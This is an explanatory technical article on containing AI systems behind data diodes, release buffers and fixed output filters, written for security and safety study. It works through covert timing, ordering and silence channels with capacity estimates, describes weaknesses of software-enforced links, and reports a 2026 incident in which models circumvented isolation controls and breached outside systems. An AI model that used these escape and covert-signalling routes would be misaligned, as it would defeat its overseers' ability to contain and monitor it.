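# One-way, filtered output channels for containing AI systems

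## What the design is and which way the link points

A one-way, filtered output channel lets messages leave an AI system by a single route, in one direction, and only after passing a check that the system cannot alter. Government agencies developed the first hardware one-way links in the 1980s and 1990s to join networks with different levels of secrecy, and operators of power plants, railways and oil facilities later adopted them to keep internet attackers away from machinery. Putting an AI system behind such a link is a form of containment, which means limiting what the system can affect by restricting its channels to the outside, whatever its intentions. Containment appeals to people who doubt that they can verify a model's intentions, because the argument for it rests on wires, timers and lists of permitted messages. How much that argument can establish depends heavily on what kind of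 message goes through and which side of the link the dangerous equipment is on.

### The parts, and a water plant

A message passes through the parts of the design in roughly this order. The AI system writes the message and sends it out over a one-way link, which is any hardware or software connection meant to carry data in only one direction. If hardware enforces the direction, usually with an optical sender facing a receiver that cannot transmit, the link is called a data diode. The message then waits in a release buffer, which releases messages on its own schedule so that the AI system cannot signal anything by choosing when to send. Next, a fixed output filter checks the message against rules that the AI system cannot change. Messages that pass go to a reader, which is a person, a program or another model that receives the message and may act on it. The last part is critical control,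 the equipment and software whose wrong action could cause serious harm. In a factory or a utility, this is mostly operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or drive physical processes. The order can vary because a filter may sit on either side of the link. In some designs, the reader and the critical controller are the same machine.

In an imaginary water-treatment plant, a model advises on the dose of chlorine used to kill germs. In one version, the model picks one of 16 settings once an hour, from 0.5 to 2.0 milligrams per litre in steps of 0.1. This is enumerated output, meaning that every possible message comes from a finite list that someone wrote in advance. In the other version, the model writes a report of 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about a page, describing the state of the water and recommending what to do. This is free-form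 output, which the model composes without a list of permitted messages. Code and plans are also free-form output.

A choice among 16 settings carries four bits of information, so the hourly version sends at most 96 bits a day through the content of its messages. If the model writing the report has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^500 possible 500-token reports, and a single report can carry up to about 8,300 bits. Most of those reports would be gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for anyone to read. With only 16 settings, an engineer can go through them all before switching the system on and work out what happens if the model picks the worst one at the worst time. The result could still be bad, because the list includes 0.5 mg/L, which may be much too little after a storm has washed soil into the reservoir.

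### Why secrecy and integrity call for opposite links

The plant's computers may need two kinds of protection, confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that outsiders should not learn what the computers hold. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report written for the US Air Force, defined integrity as a property of a subsystem that can be trusted to adhere to a well-defined code of behaviour. For the chlorine controller, integrity means that it keeps dosing as its engineers intended and that nobody without the authority can make it do otherwise.

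Computer scientists worked out rules for both in the 1970s. The Bell–LaPadula model, which began with *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), gives every program and file a security level. A program can read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. Information can then move only upward, towards greater secrecy, even if the programs handling it misbehave.

The Biba model, which MITRE presented as the "dual" of that policy, reverses the rules. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to data no more trustworthy than itself, so information moves only downward, from more trusted parts of a system to less trusted ones.

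A one-way link must carry data only inward to protect a machine's secrets, and only outward to protect its behaviour. For example, a classified defence network can take in data from the internet through a diode and send nothing back. At a dam, the diode carries data out, because people living downstream need figures on the outflow but should not be able to control the floodgates. Giving the same machine both protections in full would mean having no link at all.

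### Three placements

"An AI behind a one-way link" can describe three arrangements, and a guarantee that holds in one of them may be worthless in another.

In the monitoring placement, plant data flows to the AI system and nothing returns, which protects the plant. Sensor readings on chlorine, flow and acidity cross to the model's computer, but neither the model nor an intruder who has taken over that computer can use the link to affect the dosing pump. This is the arrangement at the dam, with an AI system added to the recipients of the data. It satisfies Biba's rules because data travels from the trusted controller to the less trusted model. It does not keep the readings secret from the AI side. Nor does the diode stop the model's advice from reaching the pump through an operator who reads the model's screen and then turns a dial.

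In the advisory placement, AI output flows to people and nothing returns to the AI system. The link protects the AI system's machine from tampering and keeps the AI from learning what its readers know, including how they reacted to its last message. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, a survey of how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks) without letting it escape, argued that past some level of intelligence an untrusted system should not hold two-way conversations. Part of their evidence was a role-play in which the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI, persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let him out, although they stood to gain money by refusing. Others later repeated the result. This is informal evidence about one human persuading others, but it shows why withholding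 feedback matters for safety, since a system that cannot hear objections cannot adapt its arguments to them.

People who read the output are still exposed to its content. A confined system that only answers questions is usually called an *Oracle AI*. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes such systems as strictly safer than general ones, but warns that humans remain vulnerable to traps, social engineering or simple dependence on the answers. The operator's questions can also create a return path, meaning any route by which the effects of an output get back to the AI system. An operator who reads Tuesday's chlorine report and lets it shape Wednesday's question has opened such a path, and a diode on the output side cannot close it.

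In the control placement, AI output flows through a filter into a critical control system. The link again protects the AI system's machine, and it stops the controller from sending plant data back along the same wire. It does not protect the controller from harmful instructions, so a diode pointing at a chlorine controller would pass dangerous instructions as well as safe ones. Any protection against them has to come from the filter or from limits built into the controller or the pump.

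Biba's strict rules would forbid the control placement, since a highly trusted controller would be reading from an untrusted source. The MITRE report listed supplying false data among the ways one subsystem can improperly change another's behaviour. It also described a looser "ring" policy, which lets trusted programs read untrusted data if they validate it themselves. The control placement is close to this, except that the filter does the validating. For the 16 settings, the filter only has to confirm that the number is on the list, and the worst outcome is a wrong dose between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L. If the 500-token report goes to a program that turns its recommendations into pump commands, it is much less clear what the filter should check for.

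A working version of the water plant would probably need both of these placements, because a model can hardly advise on chlorine without recent measurements. Readings would leave the plant through one diode, and dose settings would enter through another. Each link carries data one way, but together they make a loop. If the model sends 2.0, the chlorine level rises, and the next reading shows the model the effect of its message. The remaining protection is that anything the model sends to the controller must pass through the filter. This is useful, but much weaker than the protection the monitoring placement offers by itself.

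### From Lampson's confinement problem to the containment guidelines

The problem of confining an untrusted program while still using it predates worries about AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service program written by somebody else, and asked how to stop the service from passing the data to the program's owner. He listed the leaks he could think of. The service could write the data to a file for its owner to collect later. Less obviously, on a system that refuses to open a file for writing while another program reads it, the service could open and close files in a pattern, and a second program could recover the data by testing which files were locked. The service could also hide information in the bill, which its owner had to see, or in the load it placed on the computer. Lampson used the term "covert channels"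 for routes like the computer's load, which are "not intended for information transfer at all".

Lampson thought it quite impractical to forbid the confined program to call any other program, though this would stop the leaks. He proposed instead that the customer should determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and that the operating system should enforce this even if it had to slow the program down or generate spurious disk activity. Where that would use too many resources, the customer could settle for a limit on how many bits leaked. Much of the present design already appears in this proposal. Lampson estimated that a bill in a suitably restricted form could leak only a few bits or tens of bits. Such a bill limits leaks in the same way as a list of 16 chlorine settings, and having the operating system slow a program to a set pace is much like holding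 its messages in a release buffer.

The note also set aside a problem that the control placement cannot avoid. Lampson wrote that a service could injure its customer by leaking information or by failing to "perform as advertised", and confinement addressed the leak. He saw no general technical solution to bad output short of certifying the program, but he took some comfort in the fact that wrong answers at least leave the customer with evidence for a claim. That is reasonable for a billing program, but evidence does not undo the harm to a town that has drunk under-chlorinated water for a week. Even for leaks, Schroeder de Witt argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) that limiting the amount of information need not limit the harm, since a capable sender can use a single bit to reveal the most damaging fact available.

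Yampolskiy carried the question over to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011, though later papers usually date it 2012), responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had raised the prospect of "leakproofing" a superintelligent system and had also seen the difficulty with it. According to *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), Chalmers's point was that a machine sealed off from all information about the real world cannot help with any real-world problem. Some channel has to stay open, and Yampolskiy tried to specify which. He graded levels of communication by how much information they share, worked out a class of "safe questions" to put to the machine, and designed a protocol to keep hidden messages out of the answers, though he had modest hopes for it. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he took up the idea of covert channels, with the example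 of a machine that sends Morse code by varying its cooling fan. He judged long-term secure confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers a little more time.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) defines containment as the barriers that stop an unsafe system from falsifying tests, seizing resources or hacking its way out while researchers study it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy agreed with critics that containment is "not a long-term solution" and offered it as a tool for developing systems with sturdier safety properties. They also sorted the measures by overhead. Light containment uses software sandboxes, firewalls and virtual machines, which developers might adopt without much complaint. Medium containment adds modest overhead, for example by stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy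 containment has to hold against a superintelligence, and their first example is an output channel limited to a small number of yes/no questions, with the answers securely shuffled before release.

Babcock and the same two colleagues had already written in their 2016 survey that a multiple-choice output channel is effective against an AI that might talk its way out, but would severely hamper the system's usefulness. They predicted in the 2017 guidelines that developers in a competitive race would refuse heavy measures because anyone who applied them would fall behind. Both papers concern laboratory tests, in which researchers inspect the output and no machinery runs on it, so their reasoning applies much better to the advisory placement than to a plant that acts on what the model sends.

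Babcock and colleagues had a poor view of the barriers available at the time. They pointed out that an air gap (a complete physical disconnection from other networks) does nothing to protect the monitoring systems or to stop the AI from modifying the hardware it runs on. They also searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. A one-way link that exists only in software is open to the same kind of flaw, so its security depends heavily on what enforces the direction.

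## How a one-way link is enforced

An optical data diode carries data only one way because it leaves out the return fibre. Ordinary fibre-optic equipment joins two machines with two fibres, one for each direction. The rest of the diode lets computers that expect two fibres work with one.

### From the sending proxy to the receiving proxy

In the monitoring placement at the water plant, chlorine readings cross the diode from the plant to the computer that runs the model. The plant's equipment first sends them over its ordinary two-way network to a sending proxy, a computer that replies as the final recipient would. The proxy repacks the readings for a link that can't carry replies. A transmitter, usually a light-emitting diode or a laser, turns the packets (small blocks of data) into pulses of light, which travel through a fibre to a light sensor on the model's side. There the receiving proxy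 puts the packets back in order and forwards the readings over another ordinary two-way connection.

A light sensor cannot emit light, so nothing on the model's side can send a signal back down the fibre. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes a device by Curt Nilsen that works on this principle. Nilsen was working on arms-control monitoring and wanted people on classified and unclassified computers to see the same unclassified data.

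*An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report for the Australian defence department, showed that a one-way link can be built from off-the-shelf parts. Stevens used standard fibre transceivers, which have separate sockets for sending and receiving, and left out the cable that would have carried light from the receiving side back to the sender. He called this omission the essential part of the diode. Transceivers that send light both ways through one fibre would not work, because the same fibre could carry signals back. Some commercial products instead put a sealed unit between the two sides. The BAE Systems unit is a repeater that re-sends incoming light at up to 10 gigabits per second, with electronics that let signals pass only from input to output.

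The two proxies are computers running ordinary software, so an intruder may well be able to take one over. An intruder controlling the sending proxy could feed the model false readings, and one controlling the receiving proxy could alter the readings after they arrived. Neither intruder could make light travel from the model to the plant. In Stevens's design, too, the hardware provides all of the protection for secrecy, while the software provides the services. He thought a person could confirm the link's direction by looking at how the cables run.

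### Sending without acknowledgements

Most network software does not work across such a link. Web pages, email and most file transfers use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which requires a two-way exchange before any data moves. The sender requests a connection, the receiver accepts, and the sender confirms. Across a diode, the request arrives but the reply cannot return, so the sender repeats its request a few times and then stops without sending any chlorine readings. Even if a connection got past this stage, it would soon stall, because TCP stops sending when too much of its data remains unacknowledged.

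Simpler parts of the network expect replies too. Story and den Besten (2026) describe two examples in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*. Ethernet equipment tries to agree on settings with its partner before it will send anything, so they fed some of the sender's own light back into its receiving socket. A computer also normally has to ask which device holds a given network address, so they entered the address by hand. Stevens solved the first problem in 1999 with a third transceiver, used only to shine a steady signal at the sender.

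Diodes therefore use the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), in which the sender transmits each packet without waiting for an acknowledgement. If the packets are numbered, the receiver can detect a gap, but it cannot request the missing packet. In Stevens's prototype, a program on the receiving side listed the serial numbers of missing messages, and a person took the list to the sending side, where another program sent them again. This created a slow, narrow return path. The receiving network held the secrets in his setting, and malicious software there could have leaked up to one bit for every message sent by listing chosen messages as missing. The US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump automates the acknowledgements, which raises a timing problem that is best discussed with the release buffer.

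Without a return path, the sender has to transmit extra data to make up for lost packets. Suppose the plant sends a day's sensor log as 10,000 packets, and each packet has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being lost. The whole log arrives with probability (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90.5 per cent, so almost one log in ten is incomplete. If the sender transmits every packet twice, a packet is missing only when both copies are lost, which has a 1 in 10 billion chance of happening. This doubles the traffic and reduces the share of incomplete logs to about one in a million.

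An error-correcting code gives similar protection with less traffic. For example, suppose three packets hold the numbers 7, 12 and 5, and a fourth holds their sum, 24. If the packet with the 12 goes missing, the receiver subtracts 7 and 5 from 24 to recover it. Practical codes add more repair packets to larger groups. UDPcast, an open-source program for one-way transfers, can add 32 repair packets to every 128 packets of data, and any 128 of the 160 are enough to rebuild the group. This adds 25 per cent to the traffic instead of 100.

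Both calculations are too optimistic for a real link, because real losses tend to come in clusters. If the two copies of each packet are sent back to back, a gap of 50 packets removes both copies of about 25 of them. Story and den Besten found such clusters and designed their program, pydiode, to handle them. It sends a block of 100 packets, then sends the whole block again. The two copies of each packet are 100 places apart, so no single gap of up to 100 packets can remove both. At the end, pydiode sends a digest, a short fingerprint computed from all the data, and the receiver compares it with a fingerprint of what arrived. If the two differ, the people on the receiving side know that the transfer failed, but the sender does not.

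This matters much less for a chlorine setting than for a sensor log, because a setting fits in one packet, which the sender can easily repeat hundreds of times an hour. The controller still needs a rule for an hour in which nothing arrives, such as keeping the last dose for a while and then switching to a safe one.

### A diode for about $70

Commercial data diodes can cost more than $100,000, so Story and den Besten built one from parts that cost about $70 in spring 2025. They used two TP-Link converters, which turn copper Ethernet into fibre, and an optical splitter. The splitter sends some of the sender's light to the receiver and the rest back to the sender, whose equipment then operates as if another device were transmitting to it. They covered the receiver's unused transmitter with electrical tape.

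The receiving converter in this build still contains a working transmitter, with tape over it and no fibre attached. No software on the receiving side can connect it, but anyone with access to the cupboard and a spare fibre could. A purpose-built receiver with no transmitter inside makes the one-way restriction harder to undo, although someone could still replace the whole unit.

To measure reliability, Story and den Besten sent one gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data and compared the data received with the original. They did this 10,000 times for each combination of program and settings. The table below shows some of their results. The last column is one gigabit divided by the average time.

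| Program and settings | Computers | Intact transfers | Average time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| netcat, no protection against loss | Linux | 93.89% | 1.07 s, without its fixed one-second wait | 935 Mbit/s |
| lidi, 2% repair data (its default) | Linux | 99.29% | 1.11 s | 901 Mbit/s |
| lidi, 50% repair data | Linux | 100% | 1.61 s | 621 Mbit/s |
| UDPcast, 25% repair data, capped at 750 Mbit/s | Linux | 100% | 3.98 s | 251 Mbit/s |
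| pydiode, each packet once, no cap | Linux | 99.62% | 1.21 s | 826 Mbit/s |
| pydiode, each packet twice, no cap | Linux | 100% | 2.35 s | 426 Mbit/s |
| pydiode, each packet once, capped at 1 Gbit/s | Mac | 100% | 1.65 s | 606 Mbit/s |

Hardly any packets were lost in the fibre. With a simple test program on Linux, 99.99 per cent of the missing packets had reached the receiving computer, where a small memory buffer overflowed because the program was too slow to collect them. About one packet in 50 million was lost without such an explanation. 400,000 of these trials produced 18,484 failures, about 99 per cent of which came from three badly chosen settings out of forty.

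Slowing the sender down sometimes made transfers less reliable, although earlier work had recommended it. When the receiving program used one thread both to collect packets and to write them out, 99.61 per cent of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 32.62 per cent at 500 megabits per second. Using a separate thread for writing fixed this. Story and den Besten concluded that error correction was neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable transfers, and their results support this. At 500 megabits per second, pydiode lost nothing even when it sent each packet only once, while lidi's default repair data could not make up for a receiver that fell behind.

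The tests covered only one model of Linux PC and one model of Mac, with no Windows machines or phones, and most tests used only settings that need no administrator rights. Vendors do not publish reliability figures, so nobody can say whether a product that costs a thousand times as much loses less data. The Macs crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours of repeated sending, which Story and den Besten expect would rule them out for industrial use. Even after ten thousand successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000.

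The experiment measured delivery and did not test the link against attacks. An ordinary Ethernet cable connected the test computers so that the sender could start and stop the receiver automatically, and the computers were also connected to the campus network. This was sensible in a laboratory, but in a water plant, one forgotten cable like this would give the model a two-way route around the diode.

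For containment, the receiving program's size matters as well as its speed. In the advisory and control placements, the AI system is the sender, and the receiving program must handle whatever packets the system sends before any later filter can check their content. A malformed packet could exploit a bug in the receiving program, and the diode would still deliver it. By Story and den Besten's count, pydiode has 1,887 lines of code, which an auditor could read in a few days. The faster lidi has 3,592 but also relies on 887,355 lines written by others.

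### Firewall rules and blocked outbound traffic

Software can also make a link one-way, and it is cheaper and easier to change. An administrator can write a firewall rule that blocks every outgoing connection from a machine, and the machine's own operating system can apply a similar rule. Scott (2015), in *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, wrote that diodes do not directly replace firewalls but are well suited to jobs such as copying data out of a plant or monitoring its equipment.

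Story and den Besten write, "A network firewall is not a data diode". An attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall can rewrite its rules, but no software flaw can add the return fibre that a data diode lacks. Stevens had also judged that a firewall could do a similar job but with weaker protection. Many firewall rules govern who may open a connection, but once a TCP connection is open, data moves in both directions. A rule that only lets the plant call out therefore still lets the other side reply.

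Buyers cannot tell from a product's name which kind of link they are getting. Isode, a software company, sells what it calls an "application level" data diode, which controls the direction of whole messages, and distinguishes it from products that work on the signal itself. *Directional Network Link*, an entry in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defensive techniques, defines a one-way link as one in which signals physically cannot travel in reverse.

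*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026), a preprint from March 2026, appears to disagree. It describes a terminal for places such as clinics that runs a small language model on the device itself. Data enters through a one-way channel, and results leave as optical codes on the screen for a patient's phone to scan. Srinivasan and Vasu claim that their formal security argument holds for a hardware diode, a broadcast receiver such as a satellite dish, or a managed network connection with outbound traffic disabled. The argument requires only that the receiver does not transmit on the inbound channel during operation. Srinivasan's company, 6Hats AI Labs, has filed a patent application on parts of the design.

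The details remove much of the disagreement. Srinivasan and Vasu rate the hardware options as meeting their definition unconditionally and the disabled connection as meeting it only under correct operation. They concede in their appendix that a software flaw, a configuration mistake or a privileged program could switch outbound traffic back on, and they tell users to treat the correctness of the rules as an extra assumption. They also say that a firewall rule does not meet the definition at all. This is hard to reconcile with their own example of a disabled connection, which consists of a blocking rule in the terminal's built-in firewall and another in a firewall upstream. It is unclear why two firewall rules should meet the definition, even conditionally, if one does not.

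Contrary to the claim, the argument does not cover all three arrangements. The theorem that Srinivasan and Vasu call their strongest result is that a terminal with no network interface is not part of the institution's network, so no intruder or worm moving through that network can reach it. This is close to true by definition, but the terminal with outbound traffic disabled has a standard network card, so the theorem's premise is false for it. They include Slammer among the worms that cannot reach the terminal, but in 2003 Slammer infected a machine with a single UDP packet and needed no reply. Blocking outgoing traffic would have stopped an infected terminal from spreading Slammer, but would not have prevented the infection.

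A hardware diode pointing at the terminal does not stop such a packet either if an attacker controls the sending machine, because an inward link only keeps secrets from leaving. In this design, the terminal's behaviour is protected by a digital signature on every incoming message, which the terminal checks before using the contents. Srinivasan and Vasu say that the guarantee comes from this check and not from the transport. Their argument against remote compromise therefore depends on a safe signing key and on receiving software with no exploitable bug ahead of the check, whichever channel carries the data.

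They also assume that the terminal starts out trustworthy and defend it against outsiders, whereas containment assumes that the software on the machine may be the attacker. That makes "correct operation" a large assumption. A blocking rule on the AI system's own computer holds only as long as the system never gains administrator rights there. Moving the rule to a separate firewall is better, because the system would have to find a flaw in that machine or get its password, but the rule still depends on the people who maintain the firewall making no mistakes.

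A diode also relies on its parts being what they appear to be, on nobody adding a cable, and on the machine having no other way to communicate, such as Wi-Fi. These conditions can fail, but a person can inspect them, and software on the contained machine cannot change them by itself. Another route can easily appear, as it does in the clinic terminal. The phone that scans the screen is online and reports the start and end of each session to a central server, which can send commands back over the broadcast. If the purpose were to contain the model, this would be a return path, however good the diode.

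Hardware enforcement reduces flexibility, as Srinivasan and Vasu acknowledge. A receive-only terminal cannot send a query to check whether its credentials are still valid. An operator shutting down a compromised terminal must wait for the next broadcast and cannot be sure that the command arrived.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand. The incident is the best public evidence so far against assuming that controls will operate correctly when a capable system is looking for ways around them. However, it is a single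 case reported by the company itself, and the models ran under reduced safeguards. The models also had access to an internal service for installing software packages, so the environment was more open than a machine with all outbound traffic blocked.

The monitoring placement would have suited these tests best. Exercises and software would have entered through a diode that let nothing back out, so no packet from the test could have reached Hugging Face. The boundary would have had to enclose both the servers running the models and the computers they acted on, because an agent reads the result of each step before choosing the next. It would also have had to exclude the company's other research systems, because a diode doesn't protect machines on the same side as the AI.

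Getting the scores out would also have required an advisory placement, with a second diode carrying results and logs to staff. The diode provides less protection in this placement because the agents' packets leave through it. Safety would depend on the receiving computer only storing what arrives and never forwarding it to the internet. The control placement has no obvious use in this kind of test.

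In the exercises, models had to break into a given piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, so in principle they did not need the live internet. Without it, the evaluation would mostly have lost convenience and speed. Models could not have requested a software package when they needed one, so staff would have had to copy in a large collection beforehand and accept that some runs would fail because something was missing. The tests would have needed dedicated computers instead of shared cloud capacity. Tests of how models behave on real websites would have been impossible.

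A diode would also have made oversight more awkward. OpenAI did not run its monitoring of the models' written reasoning on these tests, but estimates that it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. With a diode in place, that monitoring would have to run inside the boundary or read the outgoing logs. Stopping a run would require either sending a command inward without confirmation or having a person operate a switch.

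Some security specialists wanted to go further. Harpreet Sidhu of Accenture, a consulting firm that sells security services, told Alspach (2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*) that such tests now need a true air gap. OpenAI announced more isolated test environments and additional network controls, designed so that compromising one component would not be enough to reach the internet. An attacker would then need several flaws instead of one, but this helps less against models that, by OpenAI's account, had already chained several flaws together.

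## How a buffer controls timing and release

A data diode controls which direction a message travels, but not when it crosses. The release buffer controls the timing by holding messages from the sender and releasing them to the reader on its own schedule.

### From arrival to release

In the control placement at the water plant, the buffer could be a small computer on the controller's side of the diode, where it can send nothing back to the model. Suppose the model sends a setting of 1.2 mg/L at 9:37. The buffer copies the setting into a packet of fixed length and format and discards the rest of the original packet. It logs the setting and its arrival time, holds the setting while the output filter checks it, and releases it to the chlorine controller at exactly 10:00. If the model sends five settings between nine and ten, the buffer keeps only the last.

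The fixed length matters because a report's length can also carry information. If a report can be 1 to 500 tokens long, its length alone can convey up to about nine bits, even to someone who sees only packet sizes.

The holding time has to be longer than the slowest check. If the buffer released each message as soon as the filter finished, a model could regain some control over the timing by writing messages that take longer to check. The log can also reveal the timing signal that the buffer removed from the output, because it contains the true arrival times and makes them available to any person or program that reads it.

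### Sixty slots an hour

A sender that can choose among n release slots can convey log2(n) bits through the timing of each message, regardless of its content. The reader can distinguish n slots, and each extra bit requires twice as many slots.

Suppose the plant has no buffer and the model sends one chlorine setting an hour, in any of 60 one-minute slots. Its choice of minute conveys log2(60), or about 5.9 bits, which is more than the 4 bits in the setting. Over a day, timing adds about 142 bits to the 96 in the settings. A filter that compares each setting with the list of 16 would not detect this signal. If the reader could tell seconds apart, there would be 3,600 slots and timing could convey 11.8 bits an hour. Delays in a real network blur arrival times, so less information would get through.

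When the buffer releases every setting on the hour, there is only one time slot, so the timing conveys log2(1) = 0 bits. The order of messages can also convey information. Ten different reports can go out in about 3.6 million orders, so a model that chooses the order can convey almost 22 bits. A buffer that always uses the same order prevents this.

### Silence and dummy messages

A fixed schedule still lets the model choose whether to send anything. If it can skip an hour, it has 17 options instead of 16, which raises the hourly total only from 4 bits to 4.09. Skipping matters much more when messages are frequent and hardly vary. If the only allowed message is "all normal" and one is due every minute, the wording conveys nothing, but the model can convey up to 60 bits an hour by choosing which messages to skip.

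To prevent gaps, the buffer must send a dummy message whenever it has nothing to release. It must also send one when the filter rejects a message, because a model could otherwise create a gap by sending a message that the filter will predictably reject.

Dummy messages work only if the recipient cannot tell them from real ones. When the model sends no chlorine setting, the buffer can repeat the last one. A second message of 1.2 mg/L could then mean either that the model chose the same setting again or that it sent nothing. Readers would recognize a page of filler sent in place of the daily report, so a model that writes such reports can always convey something by withholding one.

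Dummy messages also hide faults. If the model's computer crashes, the controller keeps receiving 1.2 mg/L and nobody notices. After a few hours of repeats, the buffer should therefore raise an alarm and stop sending, so that the controller's rule for missing settings takes over. The model could trigger that alarm on purpose, but that would draw attention to it. In *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues describe a stricter device, proposed by David Goldschlag, which shuts down the whole link if a confirmation of delivery is late and keeps it off until somebody resets it. They note that the missing signal still conveys a little information, but ends the communication at once.

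### Acknowledgements and the Network Pump

Goldschlag's device was one way to give the sender acknowledgements, which a diode blocks. The best-known device of this kind is the US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump, a buffer that randomises the timing of acknowledgements. Kang and Moskowitz designed it to move messages from a less secret network to a more secret one, in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993). They worried about information leaking from the receiver to the sender. If the sender were an AI system, it would learn something about the world on the other side through the same leak.

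An acknowledgement with no content can still leak information through its timing. *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of a malicious program on the secret network that can make each acknowledgement take either one or two milliseconds. Let N(k) be the number of sequences of these delays that add up to k milliseconds. The last delay is either one or two milliseconds, so N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2), the rule for Fibonacci numbers. The count therefore grows by a factor of about 1.618 every millisecond. Since log2(1.618) is 0.69, the program can leak about 0.69 bits per millisecond, or almost 700 bits a second. Sending acknowledgements at fixed intervals would stop this, but every acknowledgement would then take as long as the slowest.

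When a message arrives, the Pump stores it in a queue and takes over delivery. It keeps a running average of how long the receiver took to acknowledge recent messages, then delays its own acknowledgement to the sender by a random amount whose average matches the receiver's average. The sender therefore slows down when the receiver is slow, which keeps the queue from filling up, but it can learn little from any single delay about what the receiver just did. Kang and Moskowitz drew the random part from an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. If the delay had a limit, the receiver could send a clear signal by causing a delay longer than chance alone could produce.

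By their estimate, a queue that holds n messages cuts the worst-case leak to less than 1/n of what an ordinary acknowledged link allows. If acknowledgements take at least a millisecond, the ordinary link can leak up to 1,000 bits a second, and a queue of 100 messages would reduce this to less than 10.

Ogurtsov and colleagues, who built and tested the Pump independently, objected that this bound rests on three attack strategies and that another strategy might do better. The secret side passes the running average to the other side with every message, and they found the exact capacity of this channel hard to calculate. They proposed a "Quantized Pump", in which the secret side sends exactly one bit every T seconds, telling the other side to raise or lower the rate of acknowledgements by a fixed step. If T is 10 seconds, the leak is a tenth of a bit per second. With a top speed of 100 kilobytes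 a second and steps of 10 kilobytes a second, the design then needs at most 5.5 megabytes of storage. Its bound is much easier to defend than the original, but it assumes that the two halves do not also leak through a shared processor or disk.

Kang and colleagues wrote that the Pump performs as well as an ordinary store-and-forward link, but they promised almost no penalty only when no program was trying to leak. Ogurtsov and colleagues measured 10 to 12 per cent lower throughput in runs where a program was actively trying to leak, which explains at least part of the difference.

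*A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended the design to whole networks. The Naval Research Laboratory's *History and Heritage* now describes the Network Pump as filtering "without leakage of information from the high network to the low network". That is stronger than the 1993 paper supports, since that paper calculated a small leak and never claimed to have removed it. Looking back over more than ten years of work, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck reported that the pump was also difficult to manufacture and certify as a product.

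The Pump would add a return path for little benefit if the model were only sending chlorine settings, which it can repeat. It makes more sense for large transfers in which every record has to arrive. Even then, the timing of its acknowledgements would follow the reader's average speed by design, so a model could learn that its reports took longer to process on the night of a storm.

### The Secure Gateway Device

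*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a release buffer for an entire AI data centre, with a future international agreement on AI in mind. The data centre's owner wants to prove that its machines ran only the work it declared, without revealing trade secrets. An outside verifier wants to be sure that the owner isn't smuggling out the results of other work. Neither trusts the other's equipment. The design is also relevant to containment, because an AI system that had taken over the data centre would have much the same opportunities as a dishonest owner.

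The link carries data both ways, because customers send prompts and receive answers, and the Secure Gateway Device serves as a checkpoint on it. An outgoing packet first reaches an "active warden", which overwrites every part of the header that the sender could have used to hide a message. Some of the new values must be random, and whoever picked them could also hide a message in them. Each party therefore commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The warden also holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. A separate processor computes a digest of the contents, called a hash, and sends only that to the verifier. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the matching data to be sent to a separate facility for checking. Passive optical splitters let each party watch what the other's components transmit.

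An estimated 625,000 small packets fit into a 10-millisecond window on a 100-gigabit link. If the sender can choose how many to send, each window can convey log2(625,000), or about 19 bits, for a total of roughly 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose fixing both the number of packets per connection in each window and the order of the connections. They do not estimate how much the sender could still signal by opening and closing connections.

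A dishonest owner could leak information by faking hardware failures that interrupt the output. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, might have about 96 genuine failures a day. If the owner faked failures at that rate and chose where each one cut off an answer, each could convey up to 13 bits, for a total of about a kilobit a day. The verifier could look for suspicious failure rates, or the warden could add fake failures of its own.

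These leaks are tiny compared with what the answers themselves could carry. Even if the verifier re-runs the model with the same random seeds to check its answers, small numerical differences between runs leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. For the same cluster at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, nearly three billion times the capacity of the faked failures and enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable could reduce this rate towards zero, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that this is practical. Until then, if a data centre sends out free-form text, the release schedule closes only its smaller leaks.

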